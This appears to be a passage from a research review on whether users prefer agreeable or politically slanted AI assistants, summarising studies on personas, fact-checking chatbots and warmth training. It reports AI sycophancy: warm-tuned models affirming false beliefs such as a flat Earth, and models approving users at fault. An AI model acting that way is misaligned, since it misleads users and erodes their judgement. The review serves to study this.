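Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and half learn it afterwards. Suppose a participant answers B, the AI agrees, and the correct answer is C. If the participant doesn't know this yet, they have a good reason to give the AI five stars. If they already know that both were wrong but still rate it higher than an AI that gave a different wrong answer, they probably just like agreement. Favoring the AI before learning the answer corresponds to Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory that people trust sources that fit their beliefs, while favoring it afterwards corresponds to Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory that people enjoy confirmation.

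Caprini and colleagues don't appear to have published their results yet. The smallest effect in their pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, which is large, but the registration doesn't give its direction. So we don't know whether people who had just learned they were wrong preferred an AI that had made the same mistake.

### Letting people adjust the assistant

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, had 60 people set a chatbot's personality themselves, using eight sliders that ran from 1 to 5. The sliders controlled traits such as decency, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability (roughly, helpfulness) and subservience. Participants set all eight before each of three conversations, and could then change one slider after every turn. They talked about work stress, a nightmare in which a giant sandwich chased them through their old school, and a difficult team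 project.

Subservience, the slider closest to sycophancy, averaged below 3.5 in all of the most common final settings, while serviceability averaged at least 3.5 in all of them. A few participants asked for a rougher, more honest style because it felt more like talking to a friend. These results are weak evidence about flattery, since few people would knowingly ask for a subservient adviser, and the scenarios gave participants little of their own to defend.

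The study is more informative about whether one persona can suit every task. For the nightmare, 58% of participants ended up with a chatbot that was helpful, engaging, decent and profound. For the team project, the most common choice was a chatbot that scored high only on serviceability and decency. For work stress, 47% wanted a lively all-round chatbot and 38% wanted a plain one that scored high only on serviceability. Any single saved persona will be a compromise for people who want different assistants for different conversations.

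### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the word "sycophancy". Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that researchers have used it for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for holding back criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable assistant actively affirmed people's views and reasoning, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly counted how many arguments favoured each side. A reply that warmly affirmed someone but included two good objections would seem very sycophantic by the first standard and less so by the second.

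The experiments also differed in the choices they offered. The next table orders the comparisons from those involving the least agreement to those involving the most.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable against challenging, and against neutral with validation removed | 54.6% chose agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary against accuracy-first | Ordinary scored 0.64 points higher for satisfaction |
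| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic against ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic against ordinary | Ordinary scored 0.03 points higher for enjoyment and 0.07 for usefulness |

These results would be consistent if people wanted about as much agreement as ordinary assistants already give. They would then dislike an assistant that agreed much less and gain nothing from one that agreed more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level users like best.

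Mullainathan and Shleifer's model shows how a majority could choose the most agreeable assistant without wanting that much agreement. In the earlier example, a user would give their own story 9 out of 10, and a fair score is 5. Suppose this user dislikes contradiction (weight 1.2) slightly more than slant (weight 1). Their dissatisfaction with each possible score is then as follows.

| Score from the assistant | From slant | From contradiction | Total |
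|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (challenging) | 4 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| 5 (neutral) | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 7 (ordinary) | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 9 (agreeable) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The user likes the ordinary assistant best but will choose the agreeable one if only the other three are available. The weights in this example are invented, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also had no ordinary assistant to choose. Their result shows that people prefer a lot of affirmation to almost none, which is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want more affirmation than usual.

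The subject of the conversation probably also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants brought their own troubles and may have wanted comfort as much as a solution. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed a leaning a minute or two earlier, often about a puzzle they had never seen before, and many could earn a bonus for getting it right. They had little reason to defend that leaning and good reason to want accuracy. This fits Hart and colleagues' finding that people with little commitment to their view had a weaker preference for agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity or pride.

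But the subject of the conversation can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain found both halves of the pattern in conversations about policy rather than personal troubles or paid puzzles. The absence of an ordinary assistant from the choices may matter more, but none of the three experiments varied both the assistants offered and the subject.

The way researchers ask the question can also make a preference look larger or smaller. Someone who has just tried three assistants and can keep only one will choose a favourite even if the difference is slight, so a small average preference can become a clear majority. People who rate a single conversation have no other to compare it with, and may give it 4 out of 5 whether the chatbot was ordinary or flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both versions, but on different tasks, and rated each chat separately.

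One experiment could test most of these explanations by having the same people use an ordinary assistant as well as the agreeable, neutral and challenging ones, both for a personal problem and for a paid decision. If people preferred the ordinary assistant both times, the better explanation would be that they like a middle level of agreeableness. If they preferred the agreeable one only for the personal problem, the subject would matter more.

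### Choosing by label

Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study tried three unlabeled assistants. ChatGPT users, by contrast, see names such as Candid and Friendly but get no side-by-side trial.

Labeling personas could make agreeable ones less popular than they are in a blind trial. Few people would choose one called "Flattering", even if they would have enjoyed talking to it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The label "Candid" implies something close to truthfulness, and choosing it lets people think of themselves as able to take criticism.

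Labels could also have the opposite effect, by making people expect a challenging assistant to be harsher than it is. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between an AI and a human stranger to talk to about an emotional experience. Between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, depending on the study. The best predictors of their choice were how emotionally supportive and how judgemental they expected each to be. Expected quality of advice was a much weaker predictor. If people choose personas in the same way, someone who fears that Candid will judge them may avoid it even if its advice is good.

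Trying something can correct such expectations. In two of the experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to the AI or a stranger for five minutes, regardless of their choice. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). People who had wanted a human but got the AI came to expect as much emotional support from it as those who had chosen it. A short trial of Candid might similarly reassure users who had expected it to be unkind.

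The conversation also affected which partner people wanted next. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI for a future conversation of this kind, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted. If personas work the same way, the one a user tries first will have an advantage over the others.

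Choosing an assistant can also affect how people judge it. Participants who asked for the AI and got it rated its empathy higher than those who got it without asking, although an analysis of the conversations found its replies equally empathetic in both groups. A user who picks Candid may therefore like its criticism more than someone who receives the same criticism from an assistant they didn't choose. Most of the experiments on challenging assistants assigned them at random or concealed what they were, so the results may underestimate how much people would like one they had asked for by name.

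## Experiments offering a choice between politically different assistants

An assistant with a fixed political slant, unlike an agreeable one, agrees with only some of its users, so people with different politics who want agreement would have to choose different assistants. Two experiments in 2026 offered people such a choice. In both, people on the left and right chose differently, but the gap was much wider in one than in the other.

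### Choosing a fact-checker

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots that check political headlines. Both used GPT-5.1 and searched the web for evidence. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other had the same setup with right-leaning sites and principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable, and to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

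In one of their experiments, 293 Americans chose one of two chatbots and used it to check eight headlines. The menu gave examples of the news outlets each chatbot would consult, but didn't call either one liberal or conservative. One listed *The Guardian*, *The Huffington Post*, MSNBC, *The Daily Beast* and *Mother Jones*, and the other listed *The American Conservative*, Breitbart, Fox News, *The Daily Caller* and Newsmax. Participants were therefore choosing between familiar news brands, as Iyengar and Hahn's participants were when they saw headlines with logos.

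| Participants | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Most moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, which may partly explain why liberals seem more loyal to their side than conservatives. Compared with moderates, liberals chose it 13 percentage points more often and conservatives 40 points less often. Moderates may have thought that *The Guardian* and MSNBC were more reliable than Breitbart and Newsmax. If many liberals and conservatives agreed, the share who chose their own side's chatbot overstates how much liberals wanted a like-minded fact-checker and understates how much conservatives did.

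We can use Gentzkow and Shapiro's isolation index to compare these choices with news reading. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and leaving out moderates, the index would be about 30 out of 100. That is four times their figure for online news in 2009 and about the same as their figure for trusted friends. But the experiment offered no balanced chatbot, and participants had to use the same one for all eight headlines, while someone reading news at home can mix sources.

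### What the fact-checkers changed

In He and colleagues' other experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots, each for four headlines. Participants in both experiments rated their trust in every headline on a five-point scale before and after checking it. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change when people used both chatbots | Change when people chose one |
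|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People generally moved towards the chatbot's verdict, even when it was wrong or the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. Among people who used both chatbots, the chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side. Trust in those headlines rose less if participants thought the chatbot's politics were far from their own. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that fact-checks by chatbots, including the two that people consult on X, affect beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

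Choosing a like-minded chatbot did little harm here, partly because both chatbots were usually right. The left-leaning one correctly labelled about 90% of both true and false headlines. The right-leaning one correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. Both had to cite fact-checking sites, which probably kept their verdicts similar. Without that requirement, two politically different assistants might disagree much more often, and people would probably still believe them.

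Choice may have made a small difference in one result. At first, liberals and conservatives had about the same trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After checking the headlines with a chatbot they had chosen, conservatives trusted them slightly less than liberals did, even though the analysis included only cases where the chatbot's verdict was correct. This gap didn't appear when everyone used both chatbots. But the two experiments had different participants, so this is weak evidence that choosing caused the gap.

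These results are also about factual questions, such as whether a senator said something. A chatbot can check that, and a reader can follow its links. An assistant's answer about whether abortion should be legal depends much more on values, which leaves more room for slant.

### Choosing among four AI systems

*Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026) reports the other experiment, which used existing AI systems, including Claude and Grok. Törnberg and colleagues, most of whom worked on that paper, also describe the experiment in their work on political sorting. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either brand names or neutral labels, and to start with either political or general-knowledge questions.

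Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later one, when accurate answers earned money. With two equal options, a 20-point gap would mean that each party chose its favourite 60% of the time, for an isolation index of 4. He and colleagues' menu produced far more sorting. News outlets with well-known politics seem to divide people more than AI systems do, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

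People still sorted by party when they were paid for accuracy. The gap was wider in the paid task, but payment may not have caused this, because participants had seen more of each system by then. The continued sorting would fit Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory that people trust sources that share their beliefs, since people who think a like-minded source is more accurate have even more reason to choose it when accuracy pays. People who merely enjoy agreement should have been more willing to give it up for money.

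Most participants (71%) also returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four at random.

### Brand names and answers

Brand names explain only part of this loyalty. Törnberg and colleagues express people's tendency to return as a bonus in a formula, with separate values for people who saw brand names and people who didn't. Converted to percentages, these values give a return rate of about 77% with names and 65% without. Most people therefore returned even when they knew a system only by a neutral label. They may have liked its answers or just repeated their earlier choice.

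Törnberg and colleagues don't divide the partisan gaps in the same way, but ratings of anonymous answers give some evidence of how they might divide. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as gun control and immigration. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the liberal side of an issue gave Claude's ordinary answers an average of 0.70 and Grok's 0.61. People on the conservative side gave Claude's 0.64 and Grok's 0.60.

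Liberals and conservatives both liked Claude's answers better than Grok's, but the difference was larger among liberals. This could produce some of the partisan gap even if people didn't see the brand names, because liberals would have more reason to choose Claude. If conservatives do prefer Grok, its name or the reputation of its owner, Elon Musk, is a more likely explanation than its answers, at least for the versions Stray and colleagues tested.

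A brand's political reputation can be the opposite of what people see in its answers. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, reports that Americans who rated answers in 2025 without knowing which model wrote them rated Grok's as the most left-leaning of any major model's, despite Musk's campaign against "woke" AI. A Republican who chose Grok for its reputation might have got answers further to the left than its rivals would have given.

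Grok seems to have changed since then. Stray and colleagues found that its ordinary answers were about equally popular with both sides in 2026, while those of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were more popular with liberals. In October, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) described a test in which researchers demanded that two models name a candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. But the researchers used a service for software developers. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users would not usually have seen such a stark difference.

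### Whether people want an assistant on their own side

The best-known evidence that people don't choose the assistant that flatters them comes from the study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall on which Hall's report is based. The researchers asked 24 models about 30 political topics and had Americans compare pairs of anonymous answers. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

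Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to be neutral. People saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a neutral answer on the death penalty that gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers more often included words such as "balance" and "complex".

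This is good evidence that Republicans prefer a neutral assistant to a left-leaning one. It doesn't show whether they would have liked a right-leaning one even more, because the original answers leaned left and making them neutral also moved them closer to Republicans' own views.

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people judged to have no slant. But people may not notice slant in an answer they agree with, so they could have rated some of these answers highly because they agreed with them.

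Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing each answer's slant themselves. For each question, they had GPT-5.4 write one answer from each side's perspective and one that gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from people on the conservative side | Approval from people on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
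| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |

People liked an answer from their own side only 0.06 more than a balanced one, but they liked the balanced one about 0.21 more than an answer from the other side. Chopra and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among newspaper readers. A neutral assistant could therefore keep most people fairly satisfied, whereas a slanted one would please half its users slightly more and the other half much less.

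On some issues, balanced answers lost more approval. People who wanted abortion to be illegal in most or all cases approved of the balanced answer 26% less than the one from their own side. On moving money from police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". People with views like this might look for another assistant if they cared enough about the issue.

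Participants also rated an answer that gave only their own side at least as fair as one that gave both sides. This supports the suspicion that people overlook slant in their favour. Someone could sincerely ask for a neutral assistant and then choose a slanted one because it seems neutral to them.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who found a preference for neutral answers, grouped people by party. Stray and colleagues, who found a slight preference for one's own side, asked each participant about the issue itself. This may be why their results differ. A Republican who supports labour unions, for example, would probably dislike a standard Republican answer about them. If many people disagree with their party on an issue, slanted answers will look less popular in a comparison of parties than among people who share the view those answers express.

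Neither study asked people to choose an assistant and keep using it. Hall suggests in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that people may want neutral answers when they think about it, but prefer an assistant that agrees with them while they are using it.

### How users' choices could drive assistants apart

The experiments so far treat an assistant's politics as fixed. Törnberg and colleagues ask what would happen if assistants learned from the people who chose them. An assistant that seems slightly left-wing would attract more left-wing users. Those users would reward left-wing answers, and the company would train the next version on that feedback. The new version would lean further left and attract an even more left-wing audience. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral.

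They represent it with two equations. Every user and assistant has a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). The first equation gives an assistant's appeal to a user:

appeal = −s × distance between the user and the assistant + bonus if the user chose it last time

Here s is how sensitive users are to political differences. The odds of choosing assistant A over assistant B are e^(appeal of A − appeal of B). The second equation moves the assistant towards its audience while pulling it back towards the centre:

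new position = old position + r × (average feedback − old position) − k × old position

Here r is how strongly the assistant responds to feedback, and k is the strength of the pull towards the centre. The main simulation uses s = 4, r = 0.05 and k = 0.01, with no bonus for returning.

Suppose there are only two assistants, at −0.1 and +0.1. Half of the users are liberals at −0.4 and half are conservatives at +0.4. The assistants are 0.3 and 0.5 away from a liberal, so their appeal is −1.2 and −2.0. The odds that a liberal will choose the left-leaning one are e^0.8, or 2.2 to 1, which is a 69% chance. Conservatives choose it 31% of the time. If people's feedback matches their politics, the average feedback to the left-leaning assistant is

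0.69 × (−0.4) + 0.31 × 0.4 = −0.152

and its next position is

−0.1 + 0.05 × (−0.152 + 0.1) − 0.01 × (−0.1) = −0.1016

The other assistant moves to +0.1016, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.2032. This tiny change makes the next round of choices slightly more divided. After 100 rounds, the gap would be about 0.47.

The result depends heavily on users' sensitivity, s. If s were 2 instead of 4, only 60% of liberals would choose the left-leaning assistant. Its average feedback would be −0.079, and its next position would be −0.098. The assistants would move closer together, and the difference would eventually fade.

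We can't tell from the experiment with 1,884 people which value of s is right. A 20-point gap between the parties could mean that people react strongly to a small difference between systems or weakly to a larger one. Törnberg and colleagues calculate s for two sizes of gap and two assumptions about how different the systems seem to users, and get values of about 1, 2, 2 and 4. They acknowledge that the 4 used in their main simulation is near the top of this range, and that differences grow at some plausible values and shrink at others.

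In the full simulation of 5,000 users and four assistants, the assistants' final positions depended almost entirely on their starting ones (a correlation of 0.974). An assistant that happened to start slightly to the right of the others usually stayed to their right. Differences between assistants grew faster when users tended to return to the same one. They largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each assistant learned from a random mix of users instead of its own users.

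### Training models on one-sided feedback

To test whether feedback can change a model in this way, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from different audiences. One copy learned from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The model first wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions. Each simulated user then preferred the answer most popular with their party in real surveys to the least popular one. Training made the model more likely to give the preferred answers.

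The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree widely. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, gave different answers to 40.9% of them, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B, a French model. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, and every time the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. For any one model, that would happen by chance once in 32 attempts.

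For Qwen, the effect also spread to subjects the researchers had left out of training. Copies trained without any questions about one broad area, such as economic policy, still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions in that area on average. The other two models showed this less consistently. A company could therefore change an assistant's answers about immigration by training it on feedback about taxes, though some models might not react this way.

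These percentages are not estimates of what is happening to commercial assistants. Real audiences are probably much less one-sided than 90 to 10, and the researchers chose questions that divide the parties. They also trained the models fairly hard. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

Companies could prevent much of the divergence by mixing feedback from different audiences before training. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with an even smaller version of Qwen, replacing some of each copy's audience with people drawn from the whole survey population.

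| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, the two copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% was probably due to chance. This suggests that most of the original 31.9% came from the audiences. But the researchers ran each condition only once, and larger models may respond differently.

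Real people chose among four AI systems, but the feedback, audiences and repeated rounds were simulated. Nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences that one-sided feedback creates and choose assistants because of them. Törnberg and colleagues propose offering people the two trained copies without labels. If Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to choose a given copy, the loop would stop at that step, however much the copies' survey answers differed.

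The same equations could describe personas if the positions measured how much agreement people want instead of their politics. Users who chose Friendly might reward it for agreeing with them, while users who chose Candid might reward it for objecting, and the two personas would diverge. A single company can easily pool feedback from users of all its personas. That would prevent the divergence, but it could also make Candid more agreeable if most users reward agreement. Rival companies would find pooling harder because they would have to share data or agree on common standards.

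### Separation within one assistant

People with different politics can also get different information from the same assistant. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) showed an early version of this in two experiments, reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. In the first, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems used the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

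People who used a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people who used a search engine. For example, a supporter of universal health care might type "universal health care" into a search engine but ask a chatbot "How would universal health care save money?" The chatbot could answer that question accurately without mentioning taxes or waiting times. In the second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers gave chatbots opinions that either supported or challenged the user's view. People's questions were even more one-sided when the chatbot shared their opinion.

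The chatbots in those experiments were much weaker than today's, and a current assistant may be more likely to mention the other side unprompted. But the finding still shows a limitation of studies that record only which assistant people choose. Two people could choose the same neutral assistant and learn different things if each asked only about the advantages of their own position.

Assistants can also adjust to information about a user. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that stated each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions. Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested commercial assistants with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. Grok moved towards conservative users but gave liberals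 centrist answers. Claude refused most users. It engaged with conservatives more often but didn't move towards their views.

ChatGPT's memory has a similar but small effect, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the November midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The preliminary analysis found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A user would have trouble noticing that, especially without seeing other people's answers.

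## What agreeable assistants change in answers and in users

OpenAI says a persona changes how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do. If so, a user who picks the friendliest setting should get the same advice in kinder words. Researchers have tested whether this is possible by making models warmer and checking their answers. They have also tested how agreement affects the people who receive it.

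### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 answers from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten answers. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

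The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above these averages and presumably describes the worst cases.

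The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

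Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher checked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. They also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

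The most informative check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The cold answers may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, but the experiment is good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors.

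It is less clear what that something was. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the rewriting instructions, which called for caring language and an informal style, but also for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained to validate feelings could also learn to endorse beliefs, though the two are different. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that models may have picked up this link from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. The rewriting may also have softened some facts without the researchers noticing, since they compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals.

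### Warmth by instruction

A company can also create a persona by giving an unchanged model hidden instructions. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher gave three of their models the same instructions for warmth, accuracy again tended to fall. The effects were smaller than with training and varied more between models and tasks. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model.

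A persona made by instruction may be somewhat safer than one made by training, but it could still change more than the tone. Users usually can't tell which kind they have. OpenAI used a training reward to encourage its Nerdy persona, so at least one ChatGPT preset involved more than an instruction.

These results don't measure how accurate Friendly is today. The models are two years old, and a company can train for honesty and warmth together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher propose training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the answers of skilled therapists. They didn't test this, so they have shown only that warmth can reduce accuracy when nobody takes steps to prevent it.

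### Answers that take the user into account

Assistants can also become more agreeable because they know something about the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this with nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They wrote 500 short profiles of imaginary users, covering traits such as age, education and personality, and added a random profile to some questions. Another model compared the answers with and without a profile. If profiles made no difference, each kind of answer would win half of the comparisons.

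| Type of conversation | What the model compared | Share won by answers with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 27% |
| Judging a user who was at fault | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Judging a user who was at fault | Accepting the user's framing | 51% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70% |

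An assistant accepts a question's framing when it takes for granted what the question assumes. If a user asks how to make their sister apologise, an assistant that accepts the framing suggests ways to get an apology, while one that challenges it might ask whether the sister did anything wrong. Models given a profile were more sympathetic when giving personal advice, but also more likely to challenge the framing. In debates, they became more open to the user's side.

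Kelley and Riedl argue that the model's role explains this, because knowing more about someone helps an adviser advise but makes a peer keener to get along. They didn't test the same question in both roles, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. In the advice task, for example, models without a profile saw only the question, which gave them little to base a challenge on. In the debates, a profile with only demographic details affected the model the researchers checked, but unrelated text didn't, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

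The researchers also had two copies of one model argue for ten rounds. The defending copy abandoned its position more often when its opponent based its arguments on invented personal experience. Giving the defending copy only a profile of its opponent produced no significant increase. A user who says "I've lived through this" may therefore get more agreement than one who makes a general argument, whichever persona they have chosen.

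All the users in this study were imaginary. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a small study in which 38 real people talked to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers looked separately at whether the chatbot agreed too readily and whether it mirrored people's values and political views.

The advice results show that an assistant can be both more sympathetic and more willing to challenge a user, even though warmth and agreement rose together in the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained.

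### Feeling in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both AI models' answers and how those answers affect people. They first gave 11 models thousands of personal questions and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

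One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them. Comparing this with a human rate of 0% is a little unfair, because the researchers chose the posts for that verdict and individual readers may have disagreed with it. Even so, 51% is a high rate for people whom a crowd had judged to be at fault.

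Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that did one or the other. Participants rated themselves on seven-point scales, and the table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with approval than with disapproval.

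| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with answers labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues don't give these effects as Cohen's d, but we can estimate d for the real conflicts from the confidence intervals. With about 400 people in each group, the standard deviation is roughly

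standard deviation = margin of error / (1.96 × √(1/400 + 1/400))

The margin of error for feeling in the right is 0.225, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.62. The difference between the groups is 1.03, so the effect size (d) is 1.03 / 1.62 = 0.64. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose assistant had approved would feel more in the right about 67% of the time. People whose assistant had approved were also less willing to make amends (d of about −0.26).

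The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. They found that 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval (an odds ratio of 3, or a d of about 0.61). Participants didn't have to send the letters, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating on a scale.

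The people who felt less in the right may not have had better judgement. Forum users had already judged the participant to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but for the real ones the researchers knew only what the participant had told the assistant. Some people the assistant disapproved of had probably behaved well, and it may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe.

Participants had more trust in the approving assistant's competence and honesty, and were more willing to use it again (d ≈ 0.3 for each). Many called it objective or fair. This makes the problem harder for users to correct, because people who think their adviser is impartial have little reason to look for another.

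### Tone and content

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from approval. Some participants read a warm, human-like answer and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. With 804 participants, the experiment could have failed to detect an effect of a few tenths of a point, but approval had an effect of about two points.

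This is compatible with the finding that training for warmth makes models less accurate, because the two experiments tested different things. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone and kept the verdict the same, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained for tone and found that the content changed too. A friendly manner seems fairly harmless as long as the advice stays the same, but a friendlier preset may also change the advice.

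In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics from three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o, or talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The researchers instructed one version to validate the participant's views and another to question them, and gave the third no special instructions (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

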